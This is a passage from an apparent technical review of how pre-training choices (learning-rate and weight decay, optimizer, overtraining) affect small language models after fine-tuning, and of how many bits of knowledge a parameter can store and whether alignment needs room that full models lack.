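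The averages also hide differences between tests. After SFT, the 8-billion-parameter model without decay scored about 1 point higher than any decayed model on AlpacaEval and on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, but 1 point lower than the best decayed model on MMLU. In the last row of the table, about four-fifths of the gain came from GSM8K, where the model without decay scored 30.3 and the decayed model with the best average scored 22.3.

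Mid-training made the differences larger at 8 billion parameters. The model without decay in either stage again had the best average, by 1.1 points. Compared with the next best model, it was 7.4 points better on GSM8K but 5.6 points worse on AlpacaEval and 6.6 points worse on MMLU. Someone building a general assistant might well prefer the model trained with decay.

Yano and colleagues attribute the gains to lower curvature. They estimate that the decayed 1-billion-parameter models had two to three times the average curvature of the model without decay. Across the schedules, models with higher curvature tended to score lower after SFT (correlation −0.71), but this is weak evidence because it comes from only seven models.

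Another possible explanation is that models pre-trained without decay get some of their advantage from settling into a low point of the loss while learning the new task, instead of before it. During SFT, the learning rate followed a cosine schedule down to zero for every model. For the two models without decay in the first two rows of the table, the best SFT rate started at 3 × 10⁻⁴, where pre-training had left off, so their decay happened on the SFT data.

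The 2-trillion-token runs suggest that leaving out the decay does not prevent overtraining. On every schedule, including the one without decay, the base models trained on 2 trillion tokens scored higher than those trained on 350 billion, but after SFT they scored lower on both MMLU and TruthfulQA. For the model without decay, MMLU fell from 35.9 to 34.5 and TruthfulQA from 43.4 to 38.7.

That looks like catastrophic overtraining without any decay, but the runs differed in more than token count. The longer runs used larger batches, and their validation loss without decay was higher (2.63 against 2.43). Six times as much training on the same text should not raise validation loss, so the training or validation text may also have differed. Repeating the comparison while varying only the token count would be a good test of whether more tokens do harm by themselves.

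### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay, which is separate from learning-rate decay, shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and the usual λ of 0.1, each step removes 0.004% of a weight, so the effect of any one update fades over roughly 25,000 steps. Raising λ to 1 shortens this to about 2,500 steps.

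*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, by Han, Bordt and colleagues, tested whether stronger weight decay in pre-training helps a model learn new tasks later. They fine-tuned each model on twelve tasks: six that required written reasoning, five that tested language and common sense, and one that trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The table shows which of the weight decay values they tried worked best before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks.

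| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for base loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, raising weight decay (λ) above the usual 0.1 improves even the base model. At 140, raising it to 0.3 or 1.0 made the base model worse but improved results after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks. With λ at 0.3, the base loss rose by 0.012 and accuracy on general tests before fine-tuning fell from 61% to 60%. With λ at 1.0, the loss rose by 0.098 and accuracy fell to 56%. A value of 0.3 therefore looks like an improvement at this ratio, with little harm to the base model.

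At the smaller OLMo-2 budget, the advantage held when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate in pre-training, and when they varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay in fine-tuning. Stronger weight decay in pre-training also helped on the refusal task. For that task, they added between 300 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and scored the model's replies to 100 harmful prompts.

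The models that learned the reasoning tasks best also tended to end with higher general accuracy, but they sometimes lost more of what they had started with. Stronger weight decay seems mainly to make a model more adaptable, whereas SAM makes it lose less for the same amount of learning.

The gains also appear at the compute-optimal ratio, so the benefit of weight decay is not specific to overtraining. Han and colleagues found that weight decay made sentiment and topic easier to read from the model's internal activity, simplified some of the matrices that control attention, and narrowed the gap between training and validation loss. They say these links are only correlational, and none of them measures curvature. The weight decay that worked best after fine-tuning fell from 1.0 to 0.3 as pre-training increased from 20 to 140 tokens per parameter. At the thousands of tokens per parameter now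 common in small models, the best value might be no higher than the usual 0.1.

### A faster optimizer that can backfire

The choice of optimizer also matters. Muon, a newer alternative to AdamW, evens out each update to a weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. It usually reaches a lower pre-training loss than AdamW for the same number of tokens. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai et al., 2026) tested whether that advantage survives fine-tuning, using nearly 600 pre-training runs on models with 30 to 600 million parameters.

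With short pre-training, the Muon models learned new tasks better and forgot less. Past a certain pre-training budget, the other optimizer's models did better on both, even though Muon still gave the better base model. For fine-tuning on StackMathQA, this reversal came at 320 tokens per parameter in the 30-million-parameter models and at only 10 in the 600-million-parameter ones. These figures compare two optimizers at each size, so they do not show that larger models are more fragile in general.

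Part of the difference could come from switching optimizers between pre-training and fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) argues that a model forgets less when fine-tuned with the optimizer used to pre-train it. To account for this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the Muon models with both optimizers and used the best results from either.

Their explanation concerns the model's outputs rather than its curvature. Before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a score. They took the gap between the correct token's score and the average wrong score, and divided it by the spread of the wrong scores. The higher this ratio, the less likely a change in the scores is to push a wrong token into first place. Muon models had the higher ratio at small budgets and AdamW models at large ones, matching the reversal in fine-tuning. Curvature may therefore be only part of the reason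 some base models keep their abilities better than others.

### Preference training, larger models and weaker base models

No evidence from preference training or reinforcement learning supports any of these recipes. Watts and colleagues list both as open questions, and Yano and colleagues tested only SFT. SAM may also help in these settings, because it protected models against random noise and rounding, neither of which depends on the fine-tuning data. But there was no gain on MusicPile, so the benefit can fail to appear even within SFT.

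The tests also don't cover long training of larger models. Yano and colleagues used only 63 tokens per parameter at 8 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues used 20 at 4 billion. All the experiments with at least 2,000 tokens per parameter used models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. Han and colleagues warn that for very large or heavily overtrained models, a much lower base loss may matter more than easier adaptation.

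A developer could instead leave pre-training unchanged and fine-tune at a lower learning rate, which Rofin and colleagues found reduces forgetting. SAM's benefit is in addition to this, since Watts and colleagues compared the best results from about 40 fine-tuning learning rates.

Developers would probably accept a weaker base model more readily if they release only the finished assistant, since they then have little reason to care about the base loss. If they also release the base model, people will compare its scores with competitors', and 14% higher perplexity would be hard to defend. SAM in the last phase is easier to justify, because in the OLMo-2-1B test it made the base model 0.3 points worse and used about 1% more compute.

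With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the developer can make one version for release as a base model and another for post-training. Both share the long constant phase. The first then goes through the usual decay, while the second goes through a decay with SAM or straight to post-training. For a schedule like SmolLM3's, a second ordinary decay would add about 10% to the training compute, and a second decay with SAM would add about 20%.

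## How many bits of knowledge a parameter can store

A small model might also be fragile because its knowledge capacity is nearly full. Checking this requires knowing how much the model has stored and how much it could store. Researchers have estimated this capacity by training small models on artificial data whose information content they know exactly.

### Counting bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a fact has 1,024 equally likely values, finding the right one takes ten such questions, each of which halves the number of candidates, so the fact contains log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

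An untrained model can only guess, which gives the right answer a probability of 1/1,024. If training raises that probability to p, an uncertainty of −log₂ p bits remains, and the model has stored the rest:

stored bits = 10 − (−log₂ p) = 10 + log₂ p

| Probability of the right answer | Remaining uncertainty | Stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| 1/4 | 2 bits | 8 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 9 bits |
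| 1 | 0 bits | 10 bits |

The remaining uncertainty is the ordinary training loss, converted to bits by dividing it by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. A model that is confidently wrong, giving the correct answer a probability below 1/1,024, gets a negative score for that fact. A model with 4.5 million parameters that stores 9 bits about each of a million facts holds 9 million bits, or 2 per parameter.

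This works only if the model has no way to reach the answer without storing it. A model that can multiply does not need to store the product of 17 and 23. Researchers therefore use random data, which a model cannot work out and must memorize.

### Synthetic biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and chose the details of each life at random.

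| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this adds no information because the employer determines the city. The model must also learn which of the 160 million possible names belong to the 1 million people, which adds log₂ 160 = 7.3 bits per person, for a total of 54.9 bits.

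Allen-Zhu and Li turned these details into English using 50 sentence templates per detail, choosing the templates and ordering the sentences at random, so a thousand exposures to a person meant a thousand differently worded biographies. They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch, then added up the loss on the tokens that carry facts. Averaging the loss over the whole text would have been misleading because it would have included stock phrases such as "was born on".

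After 1,000 exposures, the fullest models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. When the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it.

They also fine-tuned each model to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half, to check that it could use this knowledge. The models could answer questions about most of what they had memorised, though those at their storage limit lost some accuracy. When each person had one fixed biography instead of varied wordings, models stored only slightly less, but after fine-tuning they could answer questions about almost none of it.

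### What lowers the figure

The figure of 2 bits describes favourable conditions. Some of the values below follow from ratios that Allen-Zhu and Li report.

| Exposures per fact | Change to the model or data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 2 |
| 1,000 | weights rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
| 1,000 | weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 32 experts per layer | about 1.5 |
| 100 | none | 1 |
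| 100 | Llama or Mistral architecture | about 0.8 |
| 100 | 32 experts per layer | about 0.7 |
| 100 | seven-eighths of the text is junk | about 0.05 |
| 300 | seven-eighths of the text is junk | about 0.3 |
| 1,000 | seven-eighths of the text is junk | about 0.8 |

The number of exposures matters more than the architecture. After 1,000 exposures, Llama and Mistral models stored about as much as GPT-2 models. So did models without feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as the network's main store of facts. With only 100 exposures, however, models without feed-forward layers stored less than two-thirds as much as the standard ones. Llama and Mistral models also fell behind, because they use a gated feed-forward layer that is harder to train.

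Rounding a full model's weights to 8 bits removed almost none of its knowledge, so a model can use a quarter of its stored bits for facts. Rounding to 4 bits removed about two-thirds of its knowledge, so some of the damage in the earlier quantization experiments is probably lost facts. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in released small models, which after heavy quantization still wrote rare words but could no longer define them. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one quantization package, related to GPTQ, and suggest that models may need to adapt to 4-bit weights during training.

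In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The version in the table used 8.8% of its parameters for each token but, counting all its experts, stored only 1.3 times less knowledge per parameter than an ordinary model. Its capacity therefore depends on its total number of parameters, not on the number used for each token.

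Junk text had the largest effect. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. At 100 exposures, the models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. The junk slowed the learning of the useful biographies rather than filling the models' capacity, since the models learned almost nothing about the people in it. More exposures made up for most of the loss.

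When the junk instead repeated facts about only 1,000 people, it did no harm. Marking each useful biography with a special token reduced the loss of capacity at 100 exposures from 20-fold to twofold. In real training data, a web address at the top of a page might have the same effect.

### Random strings and real text

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) wanted a measure of memorization that also works on ordinary text, where a model can predict a lot without having memorized it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, they split what a model has learned into generalization, which is information about how text works in general, and unintended memorization, which is information about the particular passages in its training data.

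To separate unintended memorization from general knowledge of the language, the method compares the trained model with a reference model that represents the general knowledge. A passage to which a model gives probability p can be compressed to about −log₂ p bits. If a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model alone and 150 bits with the trained model's help, the trained model has 50 bits of unintended memorization about it. If the trained model would need 210 bits, the figure is zero, because the method uses whichever model compresses the passage better.

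Training on random strings rules out generalization. Morris and colleagues built strings of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token contains 11 bits and each string 704. They trained models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of strings. The models memorized small sets completely, but beyond a certain set size, the total number of bits memorized stopped rising. The researchers treated that plateau as the model's capacity.

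Across 16 combinations of width and depth, models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights (bf16) and 3.83 with 32-bit weights (fp32). Doubling the bits per weight therefore increased storage by only 9%. Individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter in bf16, so the figure of 3.6 that other researchers often quote is a rounded summary. These values are lower bounds, because a better training method might let models store more.

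On web text, unintended memorization first rose with the amount of data, as it had with random strings. It began to fall near the models' capacity, as they replaced details of single passages with patterns useful for many. The loss on unseen text rose as the data approached the model's capacity, then dropped quickly once the data exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which produces generalization.

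When trained on enough text, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen passages. The passages they still memorised were mostly unusual. In one model trained on mainly English text, 17 of the 20 most memorised passages contained text in another language, such as Japanese or Hebrew.

Unintended memorization is therefore a poor measure of how full a model is. A low value can mean either that the model has capacity left or that it filled up long ago and now uses its capacity for general patterns.

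### Why the estimates differ

Three groups measured capacity again in 2026. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues used bare facts such as "Paris, capital of, France", with the object chosen at random, and looked for the smallest model that could learn all of them. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye trained very small transformers to attach a random label to each random input. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy used random sequences of 100 zeros and ones, some of which appeared far more often than others.

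| Measurement | What the model stored | Length of training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens | 1 million steps | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Basareh and colleagues | bare facts | up to 40,000 exposures | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts in English sentences | 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Song and Ye | random labels | up to 5,000 exposures | 0.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | random zeros and ones | 200,000 steps for the larger design | 0.5 to 1 |

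Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes from what the models had to store. Every token in a random string counts toward the measured total. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences and connect each fact to a name, and the measurement leaves out what it learns about the sentences.

How much a model stores also depends on how long it is trained. One model that Morris and colleagues trained had 6.86 million parameters and a capacity of 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. At 2,048 strings per step for a million steps, each of those strings would have appeared about 57,000 times. When they used 8 million strings, each appeared only about 250 times in one model's training, and that model filled little more than half of its capacity. They expected further training to close the gap.

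Short training may also explain the low figure from Nguyen and colleagues. Their numbers imply that their 12-layer models saw the rarest sequence only about 40 times. They also counted a sequence only if the model predicted at least 90% of it correctly, so the figure leaves out sequences the model had partly learned but predicted less accurately than that.

Song and Ye trained their models for long enough, but their training settings made it harder for the models to store knowledge. At each step, dropout randomly switched off 20% of the values in one part of the network, and weight decay was ten times the usual strength. The models also had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. Their capacity grew almost linearly with size, at 0.785 bits per parameter, but this slope is weak evidence about transformers in general because it was measured under one training recipe.

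The choice of which parameters to count can change the result even more. Basareh and colleagues report that the number of facts a model can learn grows exponentially with its width, which seems to contradict a fixed number of bits per parameter. But they give every entity its own token, and every token needs its own row of weights in the embedding table, where the model looks up its input. Their largest dataset has 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or 700,000 bits. The smallest model that learned all of it had 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table, or 152 bits per parameter. Including the table lowers the figure to about 2.2.

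Another of their experiments supports a value near 2 bits per parameter. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied the number of different tokens 48-fold, which moved most of the parameters from the embedding table into the rest of the network. The widths they report imply about 2.2 bits at one extreme and 1.8 at the other.

Allen-Zhu and Li made a similar but smaller choice when they left out the embedding rows for tokens that never occur in the biographies. This reduced the parameter count of GPT-2 small from the official 124 million to 88 million, so two bits per parameter on their count would be 1.4 on the official one.

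For facts that a model can use, 2 bits per parameter seems to be the best estimate, since two quite different methods give that figure. The figure of 3.6 bits better describes raw memorisation. Even the add-on weights that developers use to fine-tune models with less compute seem to hold at least 2 bits each, according to *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026).

### Estimating the size of closed models

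If knowledge grows with the number of parameters, what a model knows gives a clue to its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used this to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. The test has 1,400 questions, ranging from common knowledge to facts that almost no model gets right, such as the founding year of an obscure museum. A founding year contains about 9 bits of information, because there are roughly 500 plausible years and a model can't work out the right one by reasoning.

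Li first tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.5. The 90% range for a new model is about a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

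Refusals can make the estimates far too low, because the test counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. The estimate is 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 but 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8, a drop Li attributes to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model. Measurements of the alignment tax could have the same problem, because a model that has become more cautious in post-training may score lower on facts it still stores.

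For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in the score, compared with 41% for the parameters used for each token. This agrees with the biography experiments, which used models thousands of times smaller. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) takes a related approach, using well-known texts that models can recite, and also obtains lower bounds on size.

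Neither method measures bits per parameter. Li's questions total about 12,000 bits, a tiny sample of what even a small model holds. But the results do show that factual knowledge keeps growing with size in real models, as the capacity experiments suggest it should.

### The capacity of a model with 1 or 8 billion parameters

Multiplying bits per parameter by the number of parameters gives a model's total capacity.

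| Parameters | At 2 bits per parameter | At 3.6 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 billion bits (250 megabytes) | 3.6 billion bits (450 megabytes) |
| 8 billion | 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) | 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes) |

With 16-bit weights, these models take up 2 and 16 gigabytes, so the stored information fills between an eighth and a quarter of the space. At 2 bits per parameter, the smaller model could hold the details of about 42 million invented people, excluding their names.

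These totals are long extrapolations, since the largest models had about 500 million parameters in the main biography experiments and about 20 million in the random-string experiments. If the smaller model had seen each fact only 100 times, its capacity would be about 1 billion bits, and rounding a full model's weights to 4 bits each would leave about 0.7 billion.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model, with a capacity of 14 billion bits, could more than hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. They put the two sources together at fewer than 20.5 billion words and believe, without having measured it, that these contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or only 0.7 bits per word.

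### Why a token count does not show whether a model is full

One way to test whether a model is full is to compare its capacity with the amount of text it has seen. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama-3-8B saw 520 tokens for every bit it can store, since it was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By this measure, it would be full.

The same calculation would class every language model as full, so it cannot be used to distinguish an overtrained model from a compute-optimal one. One of the 1-billion-parameter models that Yano and colleagues trained had a loss of 2.43 on unseen text, or about 3.5 bits per token. If a model had to store all of that, it would reach its limit after about one token per parameter. Chinchilla, which was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would have been full many times over.

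Most text does not need storing in this way. Much of it repeats facts and phrases that occur elsewhere, so a new article about Paris may add nothing to what a model already stores about the city. Other text contains details, such as a product's serial number, that occur once and leave almost no trace in the model. The relevant quantity is the number of distinct bits that occur often enough for the model to learn, and nobody has measured this for a real training set.

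A model must see each fact many times to store it, so filling its capacity takes a long time even when the training data contains only facts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained for about 870,000 steps, or 86 billion tokens, to show a model biographies of 1 million invented people 1,000 times each. The biographies contain about 55 million bits, enough to fill a model with 27 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Filling it therefore takes around 3,100 tokens per parameter. With 100 exposures, a model reaches 1 bit per parameter after about 160 tokens per parameter.

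OLMo-1B's last checkpoint had also seen about 3,100 tokens per parameter, but the match is not very informative because web text differs from these biographies. Web text contains fewer facts per token, so a model would take longer to fill its capacity. It also contains patterns that take up capacity without counting as facts, which would leave less room for facts.

Song and Ye found that the time a model needs to memorise a dataset grows exponentially with the share of its capacity that the dataset would take up. Their formula gives about 37 passes through a dataset that needs 10% of capacity and about 3,100 through one that needs 50%. A small model therefore needs more exposures than a large one to learn the same facts, so no fixed number of exposures would suit every model.

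Models get better at memorising as they train. In the 12-layer models of Nguyen and colleagues, a sequence that appeared a tenth as often as another needed only about a fifth as many presentations to be memorised, because most of them came later in training, when the model had become better at memorising. After training on one set of random sequences, their largest one-layer model learned some sequences from a new set after seeing them once.

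In real text, how often a fact appears depends on more than how famous its subject is. On Li's questions about well-known places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Many pages that mention a famous bridge leave out the year it opened. Training data can therefore mention a subject thousands of times and still include one of its details too rarely for a model to learn it.

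Li's results hint that released models may be close to the limit of how many facts they can store. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models showed no measurable gain in factual knowledge over older ones of the same size. However, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a given size.

Developers greatly increased the number of training tokens per parameter over roughly the same period. If their earlier models had room for many more facts, the extra training should have filled some of it. But much of the additional text may have been code, mathematics or repeats of common facts, none of which would teach a model the founding year of a museum. Li did not compare models by tokens per parameter, so the result cannot show whether the newer models lacked room for the facts in the test or lacked exposure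 to them.

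## Whether full storage leaves no room for alignment

One explanation of the alignment tax in small models is that they have run out of space. The argument has three premises:

- A model can store only a limited number of bits.
- Long pre-training uses up nearly all of them.
- Alignment requires the model to store new bits.

If all three are true, aligning a heavily overtrained model must erase some of its stored knowledge. Marek and colleagues make the same argument about fine-tuning in general.

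A storage limit almost certainly exists. Most estimates fall between 2 and 4 bits per parameter, though better training might raise the limit.

### Whether long pre-training fills a model

The best evidence comes from very small models. Marek and colleagues pre-trained a model with 6 million parameters on English text, once with 20 tokens per parameter and once with 17,000, and then fine-tuned both versions on Spanish. To limit forgetting, they had each original model generate text, then penalised its fine-tuned version for changing its predictions on that text. This is a form of replay, the mixing of old material into new training.

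The version trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the version trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter lost some English whenever it improved at Spanish. The strength of the penalty determined the balance between the two. This looks like a real limit for models of this size, because those trained on both languages together from the start could not reach a low loss on both either.

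Marek and colleagues also set a target loss on Spanish and varied the strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the smallest and the most overtrained models failed to reach it within 100 passes through the data. Among models that started with the same loss on English, larger ones forgot less.

A second language is a lot to learn for a model that can hold perhaps 12 to 24 million bits, whereas aligning a much larger model may take up only a small part of its capacity. Marek and colleagues also judged capacity from model size and loss without measuring the stored information, so higher curvature in the overtrained models could explain part of the result.

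To show that a released model is full, researchers would have to count old and new information together. They could teach it more and more random facts while using replay to protect what it already knew. A model with spare capacity would gain bits without losing any, while a full one would lose about one old bit for every new one, however carefully they trained it. The bits are easy to count in models trained only on random strings, such as the ones Morris and colleagues trained. For a model trained on web text, there is no agreed way to count the old bits, and nobody seems to have run the whole test.

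Web text also may not fill a model with facts, because many facts probably appear in it far less often than the 1,000 times that Allen-Zhu and Li needed to fill theirs.

Marek and colleagues came closest to testing this on a released model when they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, from about 200,000 examples. With the penalty in place, the model learned Verilog, and its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell. Either the model had room, or it lost rare facts that such tests do not cover.

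### How many bits alignment needs

Suppose a model has 1 billion parameters, which gives it a capacity of about 2 billion bits, and a developer aligns it using 100,000 example answers. The total storage the answers take up depends on how much the model stores from each one, and several measurements suggest a range for that amount.

The lowest figure comes from *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, in which Tan, Du and Feng fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 addition problems. They compared its loss on those problems with its loss on unseen ones, correcting for differences in difficulty. The model had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, or 0.1 per answer. Reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy with about 57 bits.

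Answers that a model cannot work out take more room to store. Tan and colleagues also planted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in the training data for another task. After three passes over the data, supervised fine-tuning had stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model never produced the right number by chance and so was never rewarded for it.

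*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) looks for the shortest program that adapts a pre-trained model to a task. A program of 4,358 bits raised OLMo3-32B to 72.2% on the mathematics test GSM8K, although none of the unadapted models scored above 30%. The best scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, required programs of slightly more than 10 million bits.

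The table also includes an extreme case in which the model memorises a 200-token answer word for word. Each token counts as 3.5 bits, the information per token in unseen web text for a model of about this size.

| What the model stores | Bits per answer | Bits for 100,000 answers | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as from an addition problem | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.0005% |
| One random eight-digit number | 26 | 2.6 million | 0.13% |
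| Enough for the best IFEval score | 100 | 10 million | 0.5% |
| Every word | 700 | 70 million | 3.5% |

Even in the extreme case, a completely full model would have to lose only 3.5% of its information. If the loss were spread evenly, a score of 60 on a test of facts would fall by about 2 points. With the IFEval figure, the score would fall by 0.3 points, too little for most tests to detect. That figure may be too low for a 1-billion-parameter model, though, because a small model has less existing ability to draw on.

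Some fine-tuning datasets are much larger, such as SmolLM3's, which had 1.8 billion tokens. Memorising all of them at 3.5 bits each would take 6.3 billion bits, more than a 3-billion-parameter model can hold at 2 bits per parameter. Four passes over the data are far too few to memorise it all. But if the loss on those answers ended up 0.1 nats per token lower than on unseen answers of the same kind, the model would have stored about 260 million bits from them, or 4% of its capacity. Developers could measure this gap in their own runs, which would be more reliable than the guesses above.

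### How much fits in a LoRA adapter

Another way to judge these totals is by the size of the smallest add-on that could hold them. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains an adapter, made of two thin matrices, beside each chosen weight matrix. For a weight matrix with d_in columns and d_out rows, an adapter of rank r has r(d_in + d_out) parameters.

Tan and colleagues measured adapter capacity by training adapters to memorise random strings, as Morris and colleagues had done with whole models. The first four rows use a pre-trained model with 2.2 million parameters.

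| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank 16, all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank 5, feed-forward layers | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank 8, attention layers | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, rank 1, all layers | 550,000 | 2.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank 1, all layers | 1.15 million | 2.00 |

The Qwen figures were still rising when training stopped, so they are lower bounds. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter with 5 million parameters could store the 10 million bits needed for the best IFEval score, and one with 35 million could store all 100,000 answers word for word.

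In the first row, Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of the pre-trained model, and it stored about as many random bits per parameter as models trained from scratch. Earlier training therefore does not block new storage. If the model was already full, storing the new bits would have displaced some of what it knew before, but they did not measure this.

### New facts or new behaviour

Alignment might need even fewer bits if it mostly changes how a model uses what it already knows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) separated this kind of change from learning new facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 16,000 short factual questions, half about facts it already knew and half about facts it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning.

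The model first learned the question format, and its accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the model trained only on facts it already knew, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so learning to answer in a new format did no measurable harm.

They also froze the feed-forward layers and trained only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model still learned the format and kept 93% accuracy on the old facts, but it learned only 1% of the new ones. This fits the adapter measurements, in which attention layers stored less than feed-forward layers.

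Real instruction data mixes behaviour with facts. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Ordinary SFT raised its AlpacaEval score from 38.8% to 50.5% but lowered its accuracy on known facts from 82% to 79.5%. Training only the attention layers raised the AlpacaEval score to 47.2%, about 70% of the gain, and raised accuracy on known facts to 86%. The model could therefore make most of the AlpacaEval gain without giving up facts. But training on Alpaca mainly makes a model more helpful, so the result may not carry over to training it to refuse harmful requests.

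Harmon et al. (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, report that post-training base models produces low-to-moderate forgetting overall and moderate-to-large gains in mathematics and logic. These gains would be surprising if post-training worked mainly by overwriting old information with new.

### How new facts displace old ones

If lack of space caused forgetting, the damage should depend on how many new bits a model has to store. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching their model which country each of up to a million invented places was in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), while others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

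Accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but never by more than 4 points with random identifiers. Both sets contain the same amount of information about countries, so the number of bits cannot explain the difference.

The result does not show that the model had spare capacity, though. Each fact names one of about 200 countries, so a million such facts contain around 7.6 million bits, or 0.25% of the capacity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Even a completely full model could have stored them with little loss of what it already held.

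Kaplan and colleagues attribute the damage to overlap between the model's internal representations of new and old places. They created two kinds of names between realistic names and random identifiers by replacing parts of the realistic ones with random characters. With 10,000 facts of each kind, forgetting rose steadily with the overlap measured before fine-tuning, from 2.1 points for random identifiers to 10.3 for realistic names.

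A simplified model of memory suggests why. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap ρ between the two names. Over M new facts, the disturbance to an old one depends on

S = M × (average of ρ²)

so halving the overlap has the same effect as teaching a quarter as many facts. The old fact survives if the model's preference for the right answer is large compared with η√(S/d), where η is the learning rate and d is the number of values in each representation. Smaller models usually have a smaller d, so they should forget more even when they are nowhere near full.

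Replay-like methods also show that this displacement is avoidable. In the experiment with 16,000 questions, Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model when its predictions moved away from those of a copy saved after it had learned the format. The model still learned almost all the new facts, and its accuracy on old ones fell by only about 2 points instead of 15.

Learning even a few new facts can make a model forget others. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating the same statement, the model at the end answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly. When they used 24 varied examples for each fact, it answered 46% correctly. A 4-billion-parameter model can hold about 8 billion bits, so twenty facts could not have filled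 it.

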